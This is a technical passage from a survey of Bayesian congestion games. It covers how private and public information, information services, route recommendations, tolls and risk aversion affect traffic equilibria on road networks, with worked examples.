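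Uninformed drivers also gain here. Their cost falls from 20.82 to 20.77 because informed drivers leave route 1 on exactly those days when each car on it causes the most delay. The average cost also does not rise again as more drivers become informed. Because both routes have the same offset, replacing each cost a·x + b by 2a·x + b does not change the equilibrium, so the equilibrium of fully informed drivers is already the system optimum. The two thresholds of Liu and colleagues therefore coincide at 4/15.

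Liu and colleagues also describe a 1991 simulation study in which Hani Mahmassani and R. Jayakrishnan found all of these effects. Total cost was lowest when only some drivers had information, the informed drivers lost part of their advantage as their number grew, and the uninformed drivers gained too. The two examples suggest that the gain to uninformed drivers depends on whether incidents slow a road by a fixed amount or make it more sensitive to traffic.

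### Two services and three regimes

Wu and colleagues extend this analysis to any network and any number of services, whose signals may be inaccurate and correlated. They define the relative value of information of one service over another as the difference between their subscribers' expected costs. They then move subscribers between two services while keeping the sizes of all other groups fixed.

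The main tool is Ψ, the minimum of the weighted potential as a function of the group sizes. If a small share ε of all drivers moves from service j to service i, Ψ changes by about ε·(Cᵢ − Cⱼ), where Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the expected costs of drivers using services i and j. In the example with informed and uninformed drivers, Ψ is 3/4 − λ/4 + λ²/4 for λ up to 1/2. Its slope, −1/4 + λ/2, equals the informed cost minus the uninformed cost.

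Ψ is also convex. For any two sets of group sizes, the average of their equilibrium strategies is a possible strategy for the average sizes, and its potential is at most the average of the two minima. The slope of a convex function never falls, so Cᵢ − Cⱼ never falls as group i grows at the expense of group j. The relative value of a service therefore never rises as its group grows.

As the relative sizes of groups i and j vary, the equilibrium passes through up to three regimes. If group i is smaller than a threshold, all its members change routes in response to their signal, and they have lower costs than group j. If group j is small enough, its members all respond and have the lower costs. In between, neither group responds fully, both have the same expected cost, and traffic on the roads does not depend on their relative sizes. The thresholds, which Wu and colleagues compute with linear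 programs, depend on the sizes of the other groups and on how all the signals are related.

All three regimes occur in the example of the two radio stations from the start of this section. Let a share λ of the drivers listen to the first station and the rest to the second, with B = 1. If λ is between 1/5 and 4/5, a change in either station's report moves 1/5 of all traffic. Road 1 carries 0.7 when both stations report "clear", 0.5 when they disagree and 0.3 when both report "blocked". Traffic would be the same if everyone had heard both stations. Every driver's cost is 1.

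If λ is below 1/5, the first station has too few listeners to move that much traffic. They all follow its reports, and their cost is 29/32 + 15λ/32, compared with 1 for the second station's listeners. If λ is above 4/5, the second station's listeners have the lower cost instead. The stations are equally accurate, so the smaller audience gains only because fewer drivers act on the same reports, right or wrong. If the stations always agreed, audience size would not matter, because all drivers would have the same information.

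A more accurate service can leave its subscribers worse off than a less accurate one. In another example by Wu and colleagues, one service reports the true state with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent given the state. Once enough drivers subscribe to the first service, they have higher travel costs than subscribers to the second.

Within a single equilibrium, no group of drivers has a higher expected cost than the uninformed, because a subscriber can always ignore the signal and take the same route as an uninformed driver at the same expected cost. Ambrogio and colleagues note in their paper on private information that better-informed users can do worse than uninformed ones. In this model, this can only happen when comparing two different equilibria, such as those before and after drivers receive the information.

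### Choosing an information service

Wu and colleagues also let the group sizes vary by having drivers choose a free service before they choose a route. A division of drivers among services is stable if no driver can lower their expected cost by switching services. Because the slopes of Ψ are the cost differences between groups, the stable divisions are exactly those that minimise Ψ.

Usually a range of informed shares is stable. In the two-road example with a perfectly accurate service, any informed share from 1/2 to 1 is stable, and every driver has a cost of 1, as they would if the service did not exist. The average cost would be lowest at a share of 1/4, but there each uninformed driver could save 1/8 by subscribing. Like drivers choosing routes, drivers choosing services thus minimise the potential rather than the total travel time.

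A subscription fee can correct this. If the fee is worth 1/8 in travel time, drivers subscribe until the saving 1/4 − λ/2 falls to 1/8. This happens at λ = 1/4, which puts traffic at the system optimum. However, subscribers have a travel time of 7/8 and pay a fee worth 1/8, so they are no better off than before, and the provider collects the whole gain of 1/4·1/8 = 1/32.

In Braess's network, free choice can make everyone worse off. Suppose the connecting road costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a share λ of the drivers know which. On days when it is free, the informed take it and the uninformed stay on the outer routes. On other days, nobody takes it. The expected costs are

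- 5/4 + λ/2 for the informed,
- 3/2 + λ/4 for the uninformed,
- 3/2 + λ²/4 on average.

An informed driver's cost is (1 − λ)/4 lower than an uninformed driver's, so any driver who is still uninformed gains by subscribing. Eventually everyone subscribes and has a cost of 7/4, compared with 3/2 if the service did not exist. A driver who cancelled the subscription at that point would gain nothing. Here even the first few subscribers raise the average cost, whereas in the two-road example they lower it.

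Some services attract no subscribers. Wu and colleagues give an example in which all drivers choose the same one of two services, so they all have the same information. In other cases, several services keep subscribers because each is worth having only if not too many drivers use it.

In a master's thesis, *Effect of information in Bayesian congestion games*, Wu (2017) shows that with two information services the worst-case inefficiency is the same as when everyone knows the state. For affine costs, the proof of the 4/3 bound still works if the planner must route each group using only that group's signal. With edge costs held at their equilibrium values, each group already takes its lowest-cost routes given its signal, so no other strategy based on the same signals can lower the total cost, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bound fails against a planner who sees the state. For instance,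 in the previous section's example with an extra delay of 9, uninformed drivers take five times as long as informed ones.

### Learning that a road exists

Drivers may also differ in which roads they know. A newcomer may know only the motorway, while a driver with a navigation app also knows the side streets. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by giving each group of drivers a set of known edges. In equilibrium, each group uses the lowest-cost routes within its set. Edge costs are certain in this model, so an equilibrium still minimizes the ordinary potential, but only over flows in which each group keeps to the edges it knows.

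An informational Braess paradox occurs when a group of drivers learns of more roads and its own equilibrium cost rises. If all drivers belong to one group, this is the original Braess paradox, because learning of a road has the same effect as building it. With several groups, the informational paradox can occur in networks where the original cannot.

In one of their examples, drivers can go through a town or take a bypass that costs x, where x is the traffic on a given road. A short road into the town costs x/2 and a long one costs x + 3/4. Of the two roads from the town to the destination, one costs 4x/3 and the other always costs 2. The total traffic of 17/4 is split into two groups, and both know the bypass. The first group, with traffic 13/4, also knows the long road in and the road out that costs 4x/3. The second group, with traffic 1, also knows the short road in and the road out that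 costs 2.

At first, the second group and 3/4 of the first group's traffic go through the town, while the remaining 5/2 takes the bypass. Every trip costs 5/2. Then the first group learns about the short road.

| Traffic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short road into town | 1 | 3/2 |
| Long road into town | 3/4 | 0 |
| Road out that costs 4x/3 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Road out that costs 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bypass | 5/2 | 11/4 |
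| Cost of every trip | 5/2 | 11/4 |

Some of the first group's drivers use the short road and slow it down, so the second group takes the bypass. More than half of the first group is still on the bypass, so the new knowledge has made the group's trips longer.

On parallel roads this cannot happen. Suppose a group's cost rises after it learns of a new road. Call any group whose cost has risen a loser, and any road whose cost has risen worse. Before the news, losers used only worse roads, because any other road they used would still be available at no more than its old cost. After the news, only losers use worse roads, because any other group on a worse road could have used it at a lower cost before, and so would be a loser too. Total traffic on the worse roads therefore has not risen. But a road becomes worse only if it carries more traffic, which is a contradiction.

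In larger networks, routes share edges, so a route can become worse because of traffic on other routes. A network is linearly independent if every route has at least one edge that belongs to no other route. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, with a single origin and destination, the paradox is impossible, whatever the costs and the groups' knowledge, if and only if the network consists of linearly independent networks joined end to end. All such networks are series-parallel, but some series-parallel networks are not of this kind. The town network is series-parallel, but the route over the short road and the road that costs 4x/3 has no edge to itself. Without the bypass, the network would be two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, and the paradox would be impossible.

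If only one group lacks full knowledge and it then learns of every road, a weaker condition prevents the paradox, and the network only has to be series-parallel. Few real road networks belong to either class, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But their theorem shows only that for every other network there are some costs that produce the paradox, not that real roads have such costs.

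Roman and Turrini (2019) show in *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* that a ring road is also immune, even if drivers have different origins and destinations. Each driver on a ring has only two routes, one in each direction. The paper's example is a stadium where spectators leave each block through a single exit into a corridor that circles the building.

This immunity covers only the drivers who learn something. Roman and Turrini also consider the total cost of all drivers, and find that no network with at least two routes is immune by that measure. Suppose that one road costs x and the other always costs 2, and that two groups each have traffic 1. The first group knows only the road that always costs 2. The second group knows both roads and takes the one that costs x, so total cost is 2 + 1 = 3. When the first group learns of that road, it moves there too, which raises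 the road's cost to 2 and the total to 4. (The paper lists the wrong road as the one the first group knows, but its totals fit this version.) The first group's cost stays at 2, so the second group bears the whole increase.

### A fleet among selfish drivers

A delivery company or ride-hailing service can choose routes for many vehicles at once. Unlike an individual driver, it takes into account how much its vehicles slow each other down. In the fleet model by Ambrogio and colleagues from the first section, a coordinator minimises the fleet's expected total travel time, while each selfish driver takes a route with the lowest expected cost.

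In equilibrium, neither the coordinator nor any selfish driver can do better, given the messages they have. Ambrogio and colleagues treat this as the equilibrium of a two-player game between the coordinator and a fictitious player who stands for all selfish drivers and minimises their potential, taking the fleet's traffic as given. An equilibrium exists if edge costs are continuous and convex and never fall as traffic rises.

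For affine costs with positive slopes, a potential function for the whole game also shows why there is only one equilibrium. Write x for the fleet's traffic on an edge and z for the selfish traffic. The coordinator compares edges by the marginal cost to the fleet, a·(x + z) + b + a·x, while a selfish driver compares them by their cost, a·(x + z) + b. Both expressions are derivatives of the same function,

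a·x² + a·x·z + a·z²/2 + b·(x + z),

the first with respect to x and the second with respect to z. This function is strictly convex, so its average over states and messages, added up over the edges, has only one minimum in terms of edge traffic.

With curved costs, the two sides no longer affect each other symmetrically, and this shortcut fails. Ambrogio and colleagues prove uniqueness under a more general condition. Each cost function τ must be convex and strictly increasing, and the fleet's traffic x on the edge must satisfy

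2τ′ > x·τ″,

where τ′ and τ″ are the first and second derivatives of τ at the total traffic on the edge. Affine costs with positive slopes always meet the condition because τ″ is zero. If the cost grows with the fourth power of traffic, as in the standard formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, the condition fails on any edge where the fleet makes up more than two thirds of the traffic. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there may still be only one equilibrium in that case.

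In their worked example, the fleet and the selfish drivers each have traffic 1. The cost of link 1 is 4 times its traffic, plus an extra delay of 1 with probability 3/4, and the cost of link 2 is 8 times its traffic. The fleet's coordinator learns nothing about whether the extra delay occurs. Each selfish driver receives one of two messages, and the first goes to half of these drivers when there is no extra delay and to two thirds when there is. The probability of the delay is therefore 4/5 given the first message and 2/3 given the second.

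In equilibrium, the coordinator sends 2/3 of the fleet over link 1. Among the selfish drivers, 5/12 of those with the first message and 11/12 of those with the second also take link 1. Link 1 then carries 4/3 when there is no extra delay and 5/4 when there is. The travel time on both links is 16/3 in the first case and 6 in the second, even though no driver knows which case holds.

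## Choosing what to tell drivers

A road authority or navigation company often knows the state when drivers do not, and can choose how much to tell them. In the standard model, a planner wants to minimize average travel time. Before seeing the state, the planner commits to a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Drivers know the rule, so they can update their beliefs correctly after any message. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced this approach in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion, and economists also call it information design.

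### Public messages that reveal part of the truth

Sometimes the best public message is neither silence nor the whole truth. In an example by Griesbach and colleagues from an earlier section, road 1 costs 1 in state 1 and x₁ in state 2, while road 2 costs x₂ in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and let q be the probability that drivers give to state 1 after a message. Up to q = 1/2, everyone takes road 1 and has an expected cost of 1. For larger q, a share 2(1 − q) takes road 1, and the equilibrium cost is

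C(q) = 2 − 3q + 2q².

The cost falls from 1 at q = 1/2 to 7/8 at q = 3/4 and rises back to 1 at q = 1. Silence leaves drivers at q = 1/2, where the cost is 1, and full revelation also gives a cost of 1.

Now let the planner use two messages, "probably state 1" and "state 2". In state 1, the planner always sends the first. In state 2, the planner sends the first with probability r and the second otherwise. After "probably state 1", the posterior is q = 1/(1 + r), and this message comes with probability 1/(2q). Trips after the other message cost 1, so the rule lowers the average by

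(1 − C(q))/(2q) = 3/2 − q − 1/(2q).

The saving is largest at q = 1/√2 (about 0.71), which requires r = √2 − 1 (about 0.41) and gives an average cost of √2 − 1/2 (about 0.914). Griesbach and colleagues give r = 1/4 as the optimum, but recomputing the example with that rule gives q = 0.8 and a higher average cost of 0.925. Their rule does beat full revelation, as they say.

The vague message helps because it keeps drivers on both roads. When drivers know the state, they all crowd onto the same road.

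The example also shows why the planner has to commit. In state 2, the average cost is about 1.17 with the vague message and 1 if the planner announces the state. A planner who decided afresh each day would therefore always announce state 2 when it occurred. Drivers would learn that "probably state 1" means state 1 for certain, and the average cost would go back to 1.

A rule with two messages corresponds to a straight line between two points of C, and its average cost is the height of that line at the prior. The lowest average cost any rule can achieve is the height at the prior of the highest convex curve that lies nowhere above C. If C is concave, this curve is the line F from an earlier section, and full revelation is best. If C is convex, the curve is C itself, and telling drivers nothing is best. Ferguson, Brown and Marden give an example of the convex case in *Information Signalling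 with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games*. One of two roads always costs 1 and the other costs the share of drivers who take it, but drivers do not know which is which. If they believe with probability q that road 1 is the one that can congest, a share q takes it, and every trip has an expected cost of q² − q + 1. This is lowest at q = 1/2, which is the prior, so every informative public message lengthens the average trip.

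Partial revelation can also win when only the offsets are uncertain. In an earlier example, every driver crosses Braess's network and then the two-road network, and a storm both raises the cost of the connecting road from 0 to 1 and blocks road 1. Let the blockage now add B = 2, and let storms come on three days out of four. If p is the believed probability of a storm, the whole trip costs

- 2.75 for p up to 1/2,
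- 2.25 + p for p between 1/2 and 3/4,
- 3 for larger p.

Trips cost 3 on average if drivers are told nothing, and 2.9375 under full revelation. The best rule, which warns drivers on two thirds of stormy days and never on clear ones, lowers the average to 2.875. Drivers then get a warning on half of all days, and trips on those days cost 3. On the other days, a storm has a 50% chance, which is just high enough to keep drivers off the connecting road. A quarter of them still use road 1, and trips cost 2.75. Full revelation also lowers the cost to 2.75, but only on the one day in four that is clear.

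### How many messages, and how to find them

With M states, a planner needs at most M public messages to minimize average cost. If a rule uses more, the posteriors μₛ that follow its messages are linearly dependent, because each is a list of M probabilities. Some combination Σ λₛ·μₛ therefore equals zero with not all λₛ equal to zero. The planner can change the probability of each message s from P(s) to P(s) + t·λₛ. The posteriors still average to the prior, and the average cost changes in proportion to t. The planner moves t in a direction that does not raise the cost until some message's probability reaches zero, which removes that message. Repeating this leaves at most M messages. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) uses a general theorem by Carathéodory that gives a bound of M + 1.

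The posteriors are harder to find. For affine costs with uncertain offsets, Griesbach and colleagues reduce the problem to a linear program, if the planner knows which sets of active edges can occur. The planner needs only one message for each active set. C is linear over the beliefs that share an active set, so merging two messages that lead to the same set doesn't change the expected value of C.

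The unknowns are the probabilities φ(θ, S) that the state is θ and the planner sends message S. The posterior after S is φ(θ, S) divided by the total probability of S, and such ratios do not belong in a linear program. Multiplying the traffic and the travel times after each message by the probability of that message removes them. With yₑ for the multiplied traffic and t for the multiplied travel times, the condition for an active edge from v to w becomes

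t_w − t_v = aₑ·yₑ + Σ φ(θ, S)·bₑ(θ).

An inactive edge carries no traffic, and the equality becomes an "at most" constraint. The planner then minimises the sum of the multiplied travel times at the destination.

In the storm example, there are three active sets and therefore three messages. Let wᵢ be the probability of message i, and vᵢ the probability that message i comes on a stormy day. The planner minimises

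2.75·w₁ + (2.25·w₂ + v₂) + 3·w₃,

where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 3/4. Each message must also lead to beliefs for which its active set is correct, so v₁ is at most w₁/2, v₂ lies between w₂/2 and 3w₂/4, and v₃ lies between 3w₃/4 and w₃. The solution is w₁ = w₃ = 1/2, v₁ = 1/4, v₃ = 1/2 and w₂ = v₂ = 0, which is the rule above.

For two states, the planner can first list the active sets with the sampling algorithm from the section on how the equilibrium moves. The whole calculation is fast when there are few active sets, as in the Sioux Falls experiment. Griesbach and colleagues also prove that it takes polynomial time on parallel roads for any fixed number of states and driver groups.

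### The limit of 4/3

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can always find a public rule whose cost is within a factor of 4/3 − ε of the best, for any ε above zero. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe.) Griesbach and colleagues point out that this holds even with a single origin and destination and affine costs in which only the offsets are uncertain.

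The proof starts from a toll problem already known to have the same limit. The problem is to choose a toll for each edge that minimises drivers' total cost, including the tolls. In Braess's network with a free connecting road, a toll of 1 on that road lowers everyone's cost from 2 to 3/2, because all drivers avoid the road and nobody pays the toll. In a large network, it is hard to find which roads should have such a toll. Uncertain delays can discourage drivers in the same way. If a message makes a long delay on a road seem likely, drivers avoid the road, and those who use it anyway lose time. Choosing posteriors is then much like choosing tolls, so a fast method for finding good messages would also find good tolls quickly.

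Full revelation always comes within this factor of 4/3, as an earlier section showed. A planner who announces everything therefore has the best guarantee that any fast algorithm can offer, without computing anything. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and its reduction needs about as many states as the network has edges and allows any network structure. A real planner might distinguish only a handful of road conditions.

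### Recommending routes to individual drivers

A navigation app can send different messages to different drivers. An earlier section showed that no public message changes the average cost of 1 in the two-road example with B = 1 and p = 1/2. Suppose instead that the planner recommends road 1 to a random 5/8 of drivers on clear days and a random 3/8 on blocked days, and recommends road 2 to the rest.

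If everyone follows the advice, road 1 costs 5/8 on clear days and 11/8 on blocked days, and road 2 costs 7/8 and 9/8. A driver who is told to take road 1 can infer a 5/8 probability that it is clear, because more drivers receive this advice on clear days.

| Recommendation | Probability that road 1 is clear | Expected cost of road 1 | Expected cost of road 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 5/8 | 58/64 | 62/64 |
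| Road 2 | 3/8 | 70/64 | 66/64 |

Drivers in both groups do best by following the advice. Each road gets half of all recommendations, so the average cost is 62/64 = 31/32, the system optimum. The planner could also reach this optimum by informing a quarter of the drivers, but the informed drivers would then have shorter expected trips than the others. With recommendations, every driver has the same chance of being sent to each road and the same expected cost before the advice arrives. On a clear day, drivers sent to road 2 take 1/4 longer than those sent to road 1. They comply because, given what they know, road 1 is probably blocked.

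A rule that recommends routes is obedient if no driver gains by ignoring the advice while everyone else follows it. Let zᵢ(θ) be the share of drivers who are told to take route i in state θ, and cᵢ(θ) the cost of that route when everyone complies. For drivers with the same origin and destination, obedience means that

Σ μ(θ)·zᵢ(θ)·(cᵢ(θ) − cⱼ(θ)) ≤ 0

for every pair of routes i and j. The weights μ(θ)·zᵢ(θ) are proportional to the posterior of a driver who is told to take route i.

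The planner never needs any messages other than route recommendations. This is the revelation principle, which Ambrogio and colleagues prove for routing games. Given any set of private messages and the equilibrium they lead to, the planner can replace each message with the route its recipient then takes. A driver told to take route i knows only that the original message was one of those after which i was a minimum-cost route. Since i was at least as good as every alternative after each of these messages, it is also at least as good on average. Traffic does not change, so the cost is the same.

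### When recommendations can reach the system optimum

On two roads with slope 1, obedience leads to a simple test. Let D be the offset of road 1 minus the offset of road 2, and suppose that the system optimum uses both roads in every state. In the optimum, a share 1/2 − D/4 takes road 1. The marginal costs 2x + b of the two roads are equal, so road 1 costs D/2 more than road 2. Drivers who are told to take road 1 comply if the average of (1/2 − D/4)·D/2 is at most zero, that is, if 2·E[D] ≤ E[D²]. For road 2, the condition is −2·E[D] ≤ E[D²]. Recommendations therefore reach the optimum exactly when

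2·|E[D]| ≤ E[D²].

Ambrogio and colleagues prove a version for any slopes, in terms of the variance of D. The result requires the roads to be similar on average, or to differ by an amount that varies a lot from day to day. If one road is usually better, a driver told to take the other will not believe the advice is in their own interest. In Ambrogio and colleagues' example from an earlier section, where the offset of road 1 is 2 and that of road 2 is 9/5 + s or 9/5 − s, recommendations reach the optimum if s is at least 3/5. For smaller positive values of s, the best recommendations still do better than both silence and full revelation.

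In the two-road example with B = 1, D is −1/2 on clear days and 1/2 on blocked days. E[D²] is always 1/4 and E[D] is p − 1/2, so the planner can achieve the optimum only if p lies between 3/8 and 5/8. At p = 0.2, if the planner recommended the optimum, drivers told to take road 2 would switch to road 1. The best obedient rule recommends road 1 to about 67% of drivers on clear days and 42% on blocked days. Its average cost is 0.823, compared with 0.85 for silence, 0.83 for informing a quarter of the drivers and 0.819 for the optimum. Randomizing these shares would not help, because Koessler and colleagues prove that in games like this one the planner loses nothing by fixing the share of drivers on each road in each state. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim studied how far the best private messages fall short of the optimum on parallel roads, and called the ratio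 of the two costs the mediation ratio.

With more than two parallel roads, equal mean offsets are no longer enough for recommendations to reach the optimum. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that recommendations do reach it if the offsets are also uncorrelated and the optimum uses every road in every state. Their example with correlated offsets has three roads of slope 1 and offsets c + h, c + w·h and c, where h is random with mean zero. In the optimum, road 1 carries (2 + (w − 2)·h)/6. If w is between 1 and 2, the planner recommends road 1 more often when h is low, so a driver who receives this advice infers that h is probably negative. But a negative h lowers road 2's offset more than road 1's, so the driver takes road 2 instead. This problem does not arise if w is at most 1 or at least 2.

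In networks where routes share edges, Ambrogio and colleagues add the condition that a longer delay on one route never lowers the optimal traffic on another. Without it, a recommendation can reveal enough that drivers ignore it. In their example, all four routes have the same mean offset and only one edge is uncertain. Drivers who are told to take one route can infer that the uncertain edge, which is on a different route, is probably quick, so they take that route instead. All these results assume that the traffic on the edges determines the traffic on each route. When it does not, many sets of recommendations produce the same optimal traffic, and finding which of them to test for obedience is hard in general.

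### Deciding in advance to follow an app

Obedience requires drivers to want to follow each recommendation after seeing it. Castiglioni and colleagues use a weaker condition, in which drivers decide in advance whether to follow the app, knowing only its recommendation rule. Those who decline choose a route using the prior alone. This condition may suit drivers who let the app choose their route every morning, or who have a contract to follow it, better than drivers who weigh up every instruction.

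With two roads, the two conditions are equivalent, because a driver who always takes road 1 departs from the advice only when told to take road 2. With three roads they can differ. In the example by Ambrogio and colleagues, c = 1, w = 3/2, and h is 1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability. A driver who is told to take road 1 expects a cost of 1.276 there and 1.260 on road 2, and so disobeys. But a driver who must decide in advance expects an average cost of 1.260 from always complying and 1.333 from always taking the same road, so everyone signs up and the planner reaches the system optimum.

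Castiglioni and colleagues study routing games with finitely many drivers and affine costs. In their example, three researchers travel at night from Haneda airport to Yokohama, and one of the two roads sometimes has roadworks. An app sends all three along that road when it is clear. When there are roadworks, the app sends one of them, chosen at random, along that road and the other two along the other.

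If all drivers have the same origin and destination, the best rule of this kind can be computed in polynomial time. The linear program has relatively few constraints, but it has one variable for each combination of a state and an assignment of drivers to routes, which is far too many to list. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore use the ellipsoid method to solve the dual program, which has few variables and very many constraints. This method needs only a quick way to find a constraint that a proposed solution violates. Because the drivers are interchangeable, only the number of drivers on each edge matters, so finding a violated constraint becomes a standard problem of sending a given amount of traffic through a network at the lowest cost.

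When drivers have different sets of routes, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even if the costs are certain and each driver picks a single road. When costs are certain, the difficulty comes entirely from coordinating drivers.

### Drivers who do not share the planner's belief

The planner's calculations so far rely on drivers sharing the planner's prior. Hu and Ferguson study parallel roads where drivers judge recommendations by other priors. They call a rule robust if it stays obedient for every prior within some distance of the planner's. Under such a rule, all drivers will comply even if their priors differ within that range.

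In the two-road example with B = 1, let the planner's prior be p = 1/2, and suppose that the planner recommends road 1 to a share u of drivers on clear days and 1 − u on blocked days, with u between 1/2 and 3/4. For a driver who believes in a blockage with probability p′, the expected gain from following advice to take road 1 is proportional to

(3/2 − 2u)·(u − p′).

A driver's gain from following advice to take road 2 is proportional to (3/2 − 2u)·(p′ − (1 − u)). For u below 3/4, drivers comply with advice to take either road if p′ is between 1 − u and u. At u = 3/4, the gain from following the advice is zero for both roads whatever the value of p′, so no driver gains by switching.

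| Share told to take road 1 on clear days | Beliefs p′ for which drivers comply | Average cost if p = 1/2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.969 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | all | 1 |

The last row recommends the equilibrium for each state. Hu and Ferguson prove that a planner can always get every driver to comply this way, whatever the drivers believe. In the equilibrium for a known state, no driver can gain by switching roads, so beliefs about the state do not affect whether drivers comply. But in this example such recommendations achieve no more than full revelation, so the planner gives up the whole gain of 1/32 to guarantee compliance.

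A planner who cannot recommend these equilibria may have no margin for error about drivers' beliefs. Hu and Ferguson describe a planner who can only send everyone to road 1. Road 1 costs 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, while road 2 costs 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Drivers comply if they give the first state a probability of at least 1/3. If the planner's prior is exactly 1/3, drivers who think the first state even slightly less likely than the planner does will disobey.

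Fewer rules qualify when a rule must withstand more disagreement, so the lowest achievable cost rises or stays the same. Hu and Ferguson also simulated random networks with five roads and five states, in which the planner could choose from six divisions of traffic. The added cost grew with the required margin, and in some networks no rule was obedient once the margin was large enough.

### Ruling out other equilibria

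Obedience makes compliance an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria in which drivers ignore the advice. Koessler and colleagues give a non-traffic example. People can stay off a platform and get a payoff of 1, or join it and get the smaller of 4y and 4 − 4y, where y is the share who join. The platform splits people into two equal groups and invites the first group, the second group or nobody, each with probability 1/3. If everyone follows the invitations, the average payoff is 4/3. But if everyone expects the others to stay off, joining gives a payoff of 0, so everyone staying off is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each.

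The empty platform is an equilibrium because a newcomer gains from others being there, at least while few have joined. On roads, other drivers only add to the delay. Suppose all drivers in the two-road example ignored the recommendations and split evenly every day. A driver told to take road 1 would then expect it to cost 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8, while road 2 would cost 1. That driver would do better by following the advice, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to ignore it.

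Koessler and colleagues use the uniqueness of equilibrium traffic, explained in the previous section, to show when the planner can make compliance the only outcome, which they call full implementation. If each driver chooses a single road and costs strictly increase with traffic, the planner can do this for any obedient rule with finitely many possible divisions of traffic, each made up of rational shares. For other obedient rules, the planner can come as close as desired. Where routes share edges, the planner can guarantee the total expected cost but not the traffic on each route.

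Their construction divides drivers into a finite number of equal groups and sends everyone in a group the same message. Eight groups are enough for the recommendations in the two-road example. The planner tells five randomly chosen groups to take road 1 on clear days and three randomly chosen groups to take it on blocked days.

The result depends on there being a continuum of drivers. With finitely many drivers, the two-road example had two equilibria even without messages, so obedience alone does not guarantee the outcome the planner wants.

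### Adding tolls

Messages and tolls together can lower the average cost even when neither does so alone. Ferguson, Brown and Marden give an example in which road 1 costs x₁ + 1 and road 2 costs x₂ or x₂ + 2 with equal probability. Without messages, drivers split evenly and the average cost is 1.5. The even split is also the best a planner could do without using information about the state, so no toll can help. Messages alone do not help either, as in the two-road example with B = 1.

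If the planner reveals the state and charges a toll of 1/2 on road 1, everyone takes road 2 when it is quick, and trips take 1. When road 2 is slow, 3/4 of drivers take road 1 instead of all, and the average trip takes 1.875 instead of 2. The average over all days is 1.4375. If the planner could also move the toll to road 2 on the days when it is quick, the average would fall to 1.375, the system optimum.

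Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Avoiding Unintended Consequences*, derive the best tolls for parallel roads when tolls can change with the message. With these tolls, the equilibrium after each message is the division of traffic that a planner with the drivers' information would choose. If costs are affine, the toll on a road is the mean slope of its cost function times its traffic in that division, which is the delay that one more driver would add to everyone else's trips. Under these tolls, as with a lone driver, no public message can raise the average cost.

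In a numerical example by Ferguson and colleagues, two roads have costs that grow with the square of traffic, and drivers do not know the offset of one road or the steepness of the other. The planner tells them roughly where the two values lie. Without the tolls, more precise information made trips longer on average, but with them it made trips shorter. Tolls also prevent the harm that news about an uncertain connecting road can do in Braess's network. If each edge with cost x carries a toll of 1/2, drivers who learn that the connecting road has zero cost still split evenly between the outer routes, and trips take 3/2 instead of 2.

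These averages count travel time but not tolls. In the two-road example with B = 1, full revelation plus a toll of 1/4 on whichever road is better that day produces the system optimum for every p. With the toll included, though, each trip costs drivers 1/8 more than under full revelation alone, so they benefit only if they get the revenue back. Recommendations need no payments, but at p = 0.2 their average travel time is 0.823, slightly above the 0.819 with tolls.

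## Drivers who do not simply minimise expected travel time

In the models so far, drivers compare routes only by their mean travel time. Someone with a flight to catch may prefer a route that always takes 50 minutes to one that takes 45 on average but sometimes takes 90. Theorists have modelled this caution in several ways, and the choice of model affects both the predicted traffic and the value of news about road conditions. Experimenters have also tested how people choose routes when those conditions vary.

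### Adding the variance to the mean

A simple rule for cautious drivers is to choose the route with the lowest value of

mean travel time + γ · variance of travel time,

where γ measures how much they dislike variability. With γ = 0 they are risk neutral, as before. Harry Markowitz introduced this trade-off for investors in 1952, and Nikolova and Stier-Moses apply it to drivers in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*.

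If delays on different edges are independent, their variances add up along a route, as their means do. The game is then an ordinary routing game in which each edge's cost is its mean delay plus γ times the variance of its delay.

In the two-road example with B = 1, the variance of road 1 is p(1 − p), and road 2 has none. If drivers use both roads,

x₁ + p + γ·p(1 − p) = 3/2 − x₁.

At p = 1/2 this gives x₁ = 1/2 − γ/8. Raising γ from 0 to 2 cuts the share on road 1 from 1/2 to 1/4. Road 1 then takes 3/4 on average and road 2 always takes 5/4, so the average trip takes 9/8 instead of 1. Three quarters of drivers choose the road that is slower on average because its travel time is certain.

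Risk-neutral drivers who assigned probability p + γ·p(1 − p) to a blockage would split between the roads in the same way. An observer who sees only the traffic therefore cannot tell whether drivers are cautious or believe a blockage is more likely. With γ = 2 and p = 1/2, this adjusted probability is 1, so drivers act as if road 1 were certain to be blocked.

For larger p, the adjusted probability is above 1. The radio warning from the first section puts p at 18/26. About 19% of drivers with γ = 2 then take road 1, but 25% would take it if they knew it was blocked. This makes little sense, since a road is never worse when it may be clear than when it is certainly blocked. Nikolova and Stier-Moses acknowledge that critics in finance have made this objection to mean-risk rules, but argue that such choices may be reasonable for someone who values certainty enough.

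The spread of the offsets now matters too. A 1/6 chance of a delay of 3 has the same mean as a 1/2 chance of a delay of 1, but its variance is 5/4 instead of 1/4. With γ = 2, a quarter of drivers take road 1 if it has a 1/2 chance of a delay of 1, and none do if it has a 1/6 chance of a delay of 3.

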